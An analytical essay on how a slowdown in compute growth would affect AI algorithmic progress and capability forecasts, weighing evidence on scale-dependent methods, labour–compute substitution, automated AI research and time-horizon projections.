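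Suppose every new method takes 2.5 times as much compute to test as it would have a year earlier. A developer whose research compute grows fourfold a year can then test 1.6 times as many methods as the year before. If its research compute only doubles, it can test a fifth fewer than the year before. This calculation may exaggerate the problem, since researchers may be running larger experiments only because they have more chips. Barnett found that researchers with more computing power also used more operations in their papers.

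The study probably understates the compute that developers need, for several reasons:

- It counts only the experiments that researchers published, and leaves out most of their failures.
- It misses later work to check that a method still helps in large runs.
- It leaves out the private methods of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
- It covers only the main stage of training, so it says nothing about how much compute researchers needed to develop reasoning models.

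It also gives every innovation equal weight. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small tests by a University of Chicago team, who concluded that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many methods look good in small runs but not in large ones. So a developer may need little compute to come up with an idea but a lot to test it before risking a final training run on it.

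Whitfill and colleagues' main model treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. They also tried a version that gives researchers about two-thirds of the weight and compute one-third. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continues while growth in experimental compute falls from fourfold to twofold a year, algorithmic progress slows by about 30% in this version. The weights are uncertain, and using them means assuming that additional researchers can partly make up for missing compute.

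### Gains that appear only in large runs

Even after researchers have found a method, its value may depend on compute. They measure this value as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed for the same result. If an old method needs 12 × 10^18 FLOP to reach a given level of error and a new one needs 4 × 10^18 FLOP, the gain is 3.

The gain from a scale-dependent improvement rises with the size of the run. Suppose the gain is 3 at 10^18 FLOP, 9 at 10^20 and 27 at 10^22. A developer who adopts the method at 10^18 FLOP and then scales up to 10^22 will seem to have made ninefold algorithmic progress since adopting it, even though they found nothing new.

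*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested how much past progress was of this kind by taking a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapping its components, one at a time, for older or simpler versions. Each component brought a gain of less than 2×. The largest, 1.87×, came from a change in how the model keeps its internal values within a stable range. A better way of adjusting the parameters during training brought 1.67×, and a newer way of representing word order brought 1.44×.

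They then compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading type of language model before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains together gave a predicted 21.7-fold saving in compute, but the actual saving was only 7.9-fold. This is probably because old components work badly in a new design, so replacing them one at a time makes each new component look more valuable than it is. Even with estimates from other studies for better data and other changes they didn't test, the total gain was about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

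Larger runs explained much of the difference. When the researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target became more demanding. Every tenfold increase in compute cut the transformer's error by about 19% and the LSTM's by only 14%, counting only error above the floor that no model can go below. If those trends held up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, switching from an LSTM to an early transformer would bring a 352-fold gain.

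The other scale-dependent improvement was a better balance between model size and training text. Under the Kaplan scaling law, published in 2020, developers would have put most of any additional compute into larger models. In 2022, work on a model called Chinchilla showed that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The researchers calculated that this correction brought a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 budget and would bring more in larger runs. They assumed that developers had followed the older rule, which many may not have done.

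Improvements that don't depend on scale contribute a further factor of 2.6, which brings the total to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured in doublings, the two scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of that total.

Stopping compute growth would remove less than 88% of algorithmic progress, because transformers were already better than LSTMs in small runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much progress would have remained, using the paper's first version, which gave a higher total of about 21,400-fold. If every run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the total would have been 155-fold, and algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. So halting compute growth would have removed about half of algorithmic progress and, by the same reasoning, halving compute growth would have removed about a quarter.

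A forecaster may need to subtract less than this, because the size of the effect depends on the older method used for comparison. *On the Origin* illustrates this with a series of ever-larger modern transformers. Their algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not when compared with ordinary transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

Whitfill and colleagues measured the effect of compute in recent transformers, so their elasticity estimate already includes the transformer's growing advantage in large runs. If a forecaster uses that estimate and also lowers the forecast of algorithmic progress because transformers need scale, the forecaster counts the same loss twice. Only scale-dependent methods newer than the transformers they studied would add to the loss.

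Such methods may well exist. *On the Origin* assumes a constant gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. But Forethought cites two studies that suggest the gain grows with compute, though they differ widely on its size. One put it at 7 for runs of 10^22 FLOP, and the other at 20 for runs of only 10^20.

### How far to trust the evidence on scale

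All the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. The researchers extended the results across at least four orders of magnitude in compute, so small errors in the measured trends lead to very large errors in the estimate. When they changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the estimated total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers spent years tuning them, as they have with transformers.

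Other evidence suggests that many improvements don't need scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, gains were about the same for models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger for the smaller model. Patel and Han suspect that selecting training text carefully matters less for large models, because they have room to learn from worse text too. Forethought cites a paper's claim that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the text at all. If compute grows more slowly, methods like filtering will lose their value more slowly than if compute kept growing at its past rate.

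Post-training is the largest gap in the evidence. *On the Origin* covers methods up to 2023 and leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. Developers reward the model when it solves a problem, so it has to solve some problems before it can learn. Forethought therefore thinks the gains from this training probably depend on scale, but nobody has measured how they change with compute.

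Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. This is good evidence that progress doesn't always need larger training runs. But developers' total compute was still growing quickly, so the observation can't show what would happen if growth in research compute slowed too.

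### Whether scarcity would make developers more efficient

A compute slowdown would also change what researchers work on. Suppose a new method saves 30% of the compute in a training run. A developer could get the same benefit by waiting for more chips, which would take about three months if compute grows fourfold a year and about six months if it only doubles. The longer wait makes saving compute more valuable, so developers have a reason to put more people on it. Barnett expects that researchers would also run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

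Chinese companies provide the best-known examples. US export controls and related Dutch and Japanese rules have limited their access to chips. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, reports that they have responded with their own innovations. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 was the best open model of its kind when it came out, and took about a tenth as much compute as Llama 3. Its developers reduced the memory needed for long texts, improved the mixture-of-experts design and trained the model to predict several pieces of text at once. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that a later DeepSeek model nearly matched GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute.

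These companies could also borrow from others, though. Of the 17 innovations Barnett counted in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed only five, and even that may overstate its share because developers tend to cite their own work. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to use as training data. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that borrowed ideas probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. It takes time to work out which ideas matter, and then perhaps three months to train a new model, while the leaders keep improving.

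If compute growth slowed for the whole industry, developers would have no leader with more compute to learn from. The leading developers also already have strong reasons to save compute, since chips are scarce and they spend billions of dollars on them. DeepSeek's success shows that a skilled team can find large savings under pressure, but the industry as a whole would probably find smaller ones.

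### How much algorithmic progress would fall

The table shows how algorithmic progress changes if growth in both training and experimental compute falls from fourfold to twofold a year, which halves the number of doublings. The second row uses Forethought's figures, and the third uses the version by Whitfill and colleagues in which compute has a third of the weight. The fourth combines them by assuming that half of algorithmic progress comes from larger runs and half from new discoveries.

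| Assumption | Fall in algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| Only researchers matter | 0% |
| Half of progress comes from larger runs, and discovery doesn't depend on compute | about 25% |
| Discovery depends partly on compute, and gains don't depend on scale | about 30% |
| Discovery depends partly on compute, and half of progress comes from larger runs | about 40% |
| Experimental compute is the only input | 50% |

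A reasonable central estimate is a fall of about a third, with roughly an 80% chance of a fall between 15% and 50%. The 40% case is probably somewhat too high for forecasts based on recent models, because the elasticity already includes part of the benefit of scale, and developers would put more effort into efficiency. Some fall is likely, because developers choose to spend so much on experiments. The fall could exceed 50% if the next important methods only work in runs larger than developers can afford.

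If algorithms have been improving 3.5-fold a year, a fall of a third would reduce that to about 2.3-fold, with a range of 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold. The change wouldn't be immediate, because in Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress takes months to adjust to a new rate of compute growth.

The estimate also assumes that growth in research compute slows as much as growth in training compute. If only the largest training runs grow more slowly, as may have been happening since 2025, researchers can keep testing new methods at the old pace. Algorithmic progress would then slow by at most about a quarter. But if growth in research compute slows more than growth in total compute, because more chips go to serving customers, the forecaster should base the estimate on research compute.

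## Judging whether automated research can make up for missing compute

A compute slowdown would slow algorithmic progress by about a third if people did all the research, but AI systems now do a growing share of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Some forecasters therefore expect algorithms to improve faster while compute growth slows.

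If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, algorithms must improve sevenfold a year instead of 3.5-fold to keep effective compute on trend. Without AI's help, researchers would manage about 2.3-fold, so AI would have to make algorithmic progress more than twice as fast, measured in doublings per year.

### More researchers with the same compute

AI systems that do research add to a developer's research labour. How much this helps when compute is scarce depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If developers use 2% more compute per researcher when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is 2.

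A common formula for research effort is R = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where K is experimental compute, L is labour, and s is 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity. The halves give compute and labour equal weight. If labour rises tenfold and compute stays fixed, three cases show the range of results:

- With no substitution (an elasticity of 0), every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test. Researchers have ten times as many ideas but can't test any more of them, so research effort doesn't rise.
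- In the middle case (an elasticity of 1), research effort is the square root of labour times compute. It rises by the square root of ten, or about 3.2×.
- With easy substitution (an elasticity of 2.58), researchers make up for much of the missing compute by choosing and designing experiments better. Research effort rises about 4.6×.

The differences become much larger as labour grows, which matters because a developer can run many copies of an AI researcher. The table also includes an elasticity of 0.61, the value Epoch AI uses in its model of AI automation.

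| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10× labour | Research effort with 1,000× labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.61 | 2.1× | 2.9× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× |

If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, however many researchers there are. At 0.61, with labour and compute weighted equally, the ceiling is about 3× the starting level. The weights also affect the result. In the middle case, where the elasticity is 1, tenfold labour would raise research effort 3.2× with equal weights, or 4.6× if labour had two-thirds of the weight.

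These cases are harsher than a compute slowdown, in which experimental compute keeps growing. If compute doubles, so does the ceiling. Much of the research on this question is about whether AI could cause a software intelligence explosion, meaning progress that keeps accelerating with no additional compute. Automated research could fall far short of that and still make up for slower compute growth.

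### What developers' past choices show

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity by measuring how much more compute per employee AI developers used when compute got cheaper relative to wages. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and the cost of renting chips.

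Their main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. They then changed one assumption. Researchers may need to test methods in runs close to the size of the largest models, so progress may depend on how many such experiments a developer has the compute to run. This change lowered the estimate to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace compute at all.

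The same history supports both results because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of computation falls to a tenth, wages double, and the largest runs use 100 times as much compute. Relative to wages, computation now costs a twentieth as much, but the largest experiments cost five times as much. Suppose developers also spend a larger share of their budgets on compute. If the input is computation, their spending has shifted towards something that got cheaper, which suggests that it can replace labour. If the input is large experiments, the same shift happened even though they got more expensive, which suggests that developers can't do without them.

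The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption also fixes the number of large experiments a developer can run. The second version fits the data almost perfectly, but that is little evidence for it, because it explains research compute partly by training compute, and the research figures are just the training figures divided by three.

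The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It fell to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of the price of compute. At 0.89, ten times as much labour would still raise research effort about 2.9×, close to the middle case. For increases of this size, whether the elasticity is close to zero matters more than whether it is slightly above or below 1.

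### Getting more from each experiment

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in a 2025 essay that a shortage of compute would probably not stop a software intelligence explosion in its early stages. He doubted that estimates from other industries apply to AI research. Economic models of automation often use elasticities of substitution of 0.5 to 0.67, which imply that with fixed compute, even unlimited labour could raise research effort only two- to fourfold. Davidson found such low limits implausible because very capable AI researchers could run smaller experiments, make fewer mistakes and stop unpromising runs early.

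He also pointed out that algorithms had kept improving even though the largest training runs had grown so fast that developers could run fewer experiments of that size. If research depended on such experiments, progress should have slowed.

One good reply is that developers were hiring quickly at the same time, which may have hidden the effect. Another is that some of the measured progress came from using known methods in larger runs, so that progress can't show how much compute researchers needed to discover new methods. Even so, the history makes an elasticity of zero hard to believe.

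*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides more direct evidence by testing how well AI models choose experiments. It gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training text or improving a small model. Each participant could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same AI coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison.

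The main measure was how much chip time a model needed to match the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

Suppose AI directed all of a developer's experiments with 2.3 times the efficiency of its human experts. If growth in experimental compute slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, the developer's compute would fall behind its old path by another factor of two each year. The efficiency gain would make up for about the first 14 months of that shortfall. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, it would rise 16-fold a year, far more than the twofold rise needed to offset the slower growth.

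Several findings suggest a smaller gain in real research:

- The quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Most of the recent improvement came from reaching good results sooner.
- None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented component. The better ones mostly combined published methods.
- When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance.
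- The models rarely checked whether a small improvement was only random variation, which the best human participants did.

The tasks also needed only one chip, so they don't test whether AI can predict what will work in a very large run. Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ mainly on this point. However, the AI runs cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the human runs, so developers could afford to give the models much more time on each task.

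### Automated researchers need chips too

An automated researcher runs on inference compute, so a shortage of chips limits the number of these researchers as well as the number of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute and uses 90 for experiments and 10 for AI researchers, who do all the research. It then moves 40 units from experiments to AI researchers, which gives it five times as much labour but 56% as much experimental compute. In the middle case, research effort is multiplied by the square root of 5 × 0.56, or about 1.7. Had experimental compute stayed the same, it would have been multiplied by 2.2. The compute is now split equally, and moving more to AI researchers would reduce research effort.

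After that, the developer can increase research effort only by adding compute or by making its automated researchers more capable or more efficient. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same chips over more tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough.

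Tadepalli compares each rate of improvement with growth in research staff, which he puts at about 2.4-fold a year. For capability, he uses the trend in METR's time horizons and estimates that every doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, which gives a ratio of 3.45, well above the required value of 1. For efficiency, he estimates 2.5-fold growth a year, which gives a ratio of only 1.07. Both ratios are very uncertain, and both exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations. Tadepalli says he chose the inputs to cover the range of published estimates, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion.

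The rate of efficiency improvement accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Chips for running AI researchers could therefore plausibly be a bottleneck even if experiments need no compute. The model is too optimistic about progress with fixed chips because it leaves out experimental compute, but it is also too pessimistic in ignoring the possibility that AI will become much better than people at choosing research directions.

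### When research would speed itself up

Automated research would make up for a slowdown much more easily if each better model sped up research enough to keep progress accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how large that effect would have to be, using one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the unit of capability. Their condition multiplies three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the result exceeds 1:

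1. *The return to research.* They estimate that algorithms and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so this is about 1.
2. *The effect of better algorithms on capability.* A 15% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about one point, so this is about 6.5.
3. *The effect of capability on research.* This is the increase in research productivity that comes from a model one point better.

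The third number must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. In other words, one more point must raise research productivity enough that the next 15% gain in efficiency takes no longer than the last.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. They assumed that AI did not speed up work at all in February 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They think 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because labour is only one input to research. But the figure is an average over more than a year, and recent improvements in models have probably helped research more than earlier ones.

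The calculation doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration, even today, because the threshold depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% estimate exceeds. If research inputs have grown faster than threefold, the threshold is higher.

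Jaffe and Sherburn added the effect of better-chosen experiments. On their tasks, efficiency doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, equivalent to about 15% more experimental compute per point. By this calculation, whether progress becomes self-sustaining depends heavily on the last part of automation. In a fully automated laboratory, the added effect would make progress self-sustaining for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would not be self-sustaining once experiments took more than about 30% of spending, and OpenAI's experiments probably took more than that in 2024.

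### The speed-up so far

Some claims that AI speeds up research refer to engineers' productivity, and others to the pace of a company's research as a whole. A fourfold gain in an engineer's productivity may speed up the company's research much less if experiments take as long as before. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low.

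METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

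凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that in the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check this conclusion.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as showing no visible bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far. This is only weak evidence that AI can make up for missing compute, because Anthropic's spending on compute had been growing about fourfold a year, which gave its AI researchers a fast-growing supply of chips. A compute bottleneck might appear only when that growth slows.

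Still, we can compare the size of the speed-up with the expected loss. The next table assumes that AI has sped up overall progress only by improving algorithms, and that growth in training and experimental compute then falls from fourfold to twofold a year, which slows algorithmic progress by a third. The last column compares growth in effective compute with its old rate of 14-fold a year, measured in doublings.

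| Speed-up of overall progress from AI | Algorithmic progress before the slowdown | Algorithmic progress after it | Overall pace after it, compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5× a year | 2.3× a year | 58% |
| 1.3× | 7.7× a year | 3.9× a year | 78% |
| 1.7× | 22× a year | 7.9× a year | 105% |

A speed-up of 1.7×, close to what METR's figures imply, would therefore be just enough to keep progress on the old trend, even if AI's contribution stopped growing. Progress would still be much slower than just before the slowdown. If AI research depends more on compute than human research does, algorithmic progress might slow by half instead of a third, and the overall pace in the last row would be 85% of the old trend.

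AI's contribution will probably grow before 2029, so a reasonable central estimate is that it will make up for most or all of a slowdown of this size. The 58% case would hold only if the current speed-up were mostly measurement error or disappeared when compute became scarce.

### Forecasts that rely on automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects automation to arrive before compute growth slows much. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's findings that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

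They reached this forecast in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028. They also took their earlier model of AI progress and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

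The methods are less independent than they look, since most use data from the same company or METR's assessment of it. The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. That forecast's failure is a good reason to expect faster automation than the old model predicted, but it also shows how little data there was for building such models.

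Changing one input can move these forecasts by more than a year. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate of improvement into the group's earlier model, its middle date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a simple extrapolation because it assumes that performance on large-scale research will improve as fast as performance on their small tasks.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also accept that, setting automation aside, slower growth in training compute and staff would slow progress. Their main disagreement with people who expect a slowdown is over whether automation or slower compute growth will come first. If AI can do nearly all research by the end of 2027, it will have a year or more of fast compute growth before growth at the leading developers is likely to slow. If automation takes until the early 2030s, researchers will have to complete it while compute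 is growing slowly.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then measure the improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make such an experiment cheaper, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

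A survey asking managers about the effect of doubling labour would probably not be precise enough. With equal weights, doubling labour multiplies research effort by 1.36 if the elasticity is 0.61, 1.41 if it is 1, and 1.47 if it is 2.58, and managers can't guess accurately enough to tell these apart. Tenfold labour gives multiples of 2.1, 3.2 and 4.6, which are much easier to distinguish. An experiment should therefore vary the inputs at least tenfold and test the resulting methods in large training runs. If AI-designed experiments on small models reliably predict what works in large ones, there is much less reason to accept Whitfill and Wu's second version.

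Developers could also publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and automated researchers, and how much compute they need each year to run AI at a fixed level of ability. The second figure would reduce the largest uncertainty in Tadepalli's model. Companies could publish both without revealing their methods.

Until then, the best evidence would come from a developer whose research compute grew slowly for a year while its automated researchers kept improving. If its algorithms still improved at least sevenfold over that year, automated research would have made up for the missing compute.

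## Turning a path for compute into a forecast of capabilities

A forecaster combines a path for compute with a rate of algorithmic progress to get a growth rate for effective compute, then converts that into a growth rate for some measure of ability, such as time horizon. The date of a milestone then depends on how many more times that measure must double to reach it.

### Combining compute and algorithms

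Suppose training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold. Effective compute then grew 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year. Doublings are easier to work with because they can be added rather than multiplied. Compute doubled 2.2 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 1.6 times, so effective compute doubled 3.8 times.

If the growth of compute halves on this scale, compute doubles 1.1 times a year, or grows 2.1-fold. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute doubles 2.7 times a year instead of 3.8, a fall of 29%. The table gives the result for other assumptions about algorithms. Its last column applies the same percentage fall to the rate at which time horizons double, which used to be once every seven months.

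| What happens to algorithms | Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Fall in doublings per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They improve as before | 3× | 6.4× | 29% | 9.8 months |
| They slow by a third | 2.1× | 4.4× | 43% | 12 months |
| They slow in proportion to compute | 1.7× | 3.7× | 50% | 14 months |
| Automated research raises their growth by half | 5.2× | 11× | 8% | 7.6 months |

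To cancel the slowdown completely, algorithms would have to improve about 6.4-fold a year, since 2.1 × 6.4 is about 13.5.

If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year instead, the fall in the first row is only 20%, because compute contributed a smaller share of past progress.

Each doubling of effective compute brings roughly the same gain in ability, so the effect of slower growth depends on how many doublings are lost. If growth drops from 13.5-fold to 6.4-fold, developers still get 71% as many doublings. People who compare the growth factors directly will overestimate the damage, because the factor falls by more than half.

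### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues published a model in November 2025 that converts a path for compute into a path for time horizons. It has two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

- Y is the 50% time horizon, in minutes.
- C is training compute.
- A is the efficiency of algorithms, so A × C is effective compute.
- F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The equation does not specify its shape.

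The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to".
- E is experimental compute.
- λ measures how strongly extra experimental compute speeds up the search for better algorithms.
- β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experimental compute raises this rate, while past improvements lower it because researchers have already found the easier ideas. When experimental compute grows steadily, the two effects eventually balance, and each doubling of E brings λ/β doublings of A. An earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI was about 0.95. If experimental compute starts growing half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast too.

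The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, about 0.45. If training and experimental compute each remain a fixed share of research compute, both grow at the same rate, and growth of the time horizon is 0.45 × 1.95, or about 0.89, times the growth of compute. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of time horizons.

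As a rough check, if compute grows fourfold a year, which is two doublings, time horizons should double about 1.8 times a year, or grow 3.4-fold. They actually grew about 3.3-fold.

The argument works only if γ stays constant, so that every doubling of training compute lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. They fitted a single slope to 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. After they allowed for different starting levels, this slope explained 91% of the variation.

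The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained its Llama models on the same amount of text whether they had 8 billion parameters or 405 billion, so the largest had too little text for its size. Replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error raised the share explained to 95%, but some levelling off remained.

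### A forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

To produce dates, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute for 2018 to 2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years, they used OpenAI's projection of its spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its past rate and that compute would grow after 2030 at the rate projected for 2029–2030. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and then slows.

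| Milestone | Forecast with the compute slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years later than the trend |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years later than the trend |

Counting researchers as well as experimental compute would shorten these delays only slightly. When Whitfill and colleagues included OpenAI's staff in their model, halving compute growth lowered the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because hiring accounts for only about a seventh of the growth in this version, and the growth of training compute slows just as much as before.

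Diminishing returns make a much larger difference. If γ falls as compute rises, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. The levelling off at the top of the Llama and Qwen data might suggest that γ does fall this way.

### Why harder milestones are delayed more

A slowdown delays only the progress that developers have not yet made when it begins. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the end of that year on the old trend arrives one year late, and one due at the end of 2030 arrives three years late. In general, the delay is the time the old trend still needed when growth slowed, multiplied by (1/f − 1), where f is the new pace as a fraction of the old one.

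We can estimate f from the published delays. A working week is 40 hours and a working month is about 167, so going from a one-week to a one-month time horizon takes about two doublings, or 14 months on the old trend. The delay grows from two years at the first milestone to four at the second, which adds 24 months, so the same two doublings take about 38 months on the slower path. Time horizons therefore grow at a bit over a third of their old pace during this period. This is approximate because the published delays are rounded to whole years.

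Requiring higher reliability lengthens the delay, as requiring a longer task does. Models reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability later than at 50%, so more of the required progress falls in the period of slower compute growth. Diminishing returns also add to the delay by raising the compute needed for each further doubling of the time horizon.

A forecaster should therefore not apply the same delay to every milestone. Even if a slowdown delays some later milestones by four years, it would be a mistake to add four years to a milestone due before 2028, which the slowdown would not affect.

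### How much the evidence supports the model

Steady growth in compute and time horizons does not show that one caused the other. Research staff, investment and the amount of training text that developers prepared also grew from 2019 to 2025. Any of these would have kept a roughly constant ratio to time horizons, so a forecaster could have built a similar model from any of them. Forecasters could separate their effects only with data from a period when their growth rates diverged.

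The Llama and Qwen comparison partly solves this problem, because training compute varied while algorithms stayed the same. But it supports only the first equation. By the figures above, training compute directly accounts for about half of the growth in time horizons, so if algorithmic progress did not depend on compute, halving compute growth would slow time horizon growth by only about a quarter. The rest of the predicted 50% slowdown comes from the second equation, which the comparison does not test.

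Neither family includes the reasoning models that now lead. Whitfill and colleagues say the evidence is consistent with their theory but not decisive.

The model's most important limitation is its explicit assumption that labour does not enter the second equation. AI researchers therefore cannot speed up algorithmic progress in the model, however capable they become. The forecast applies only if compute remains the bottleneck. It cannot help a forecaster decide whether automated research will make up for missing compute, because the model assumes that it will not.

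### Comparing the forecast with 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

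This is far ahead of the model's path. In August 2025, METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. At one doubling every seven months, that horizon would have grown to about 10 hours by November 2026. A working week is four times as long, or two more doublings, which puts the latest models about 14 months ahead of the old trend. In the model with a compute slowdown, one-week tasks arrive two years later than on that trend, and in the version with diminishing returns they arrive seven years later.

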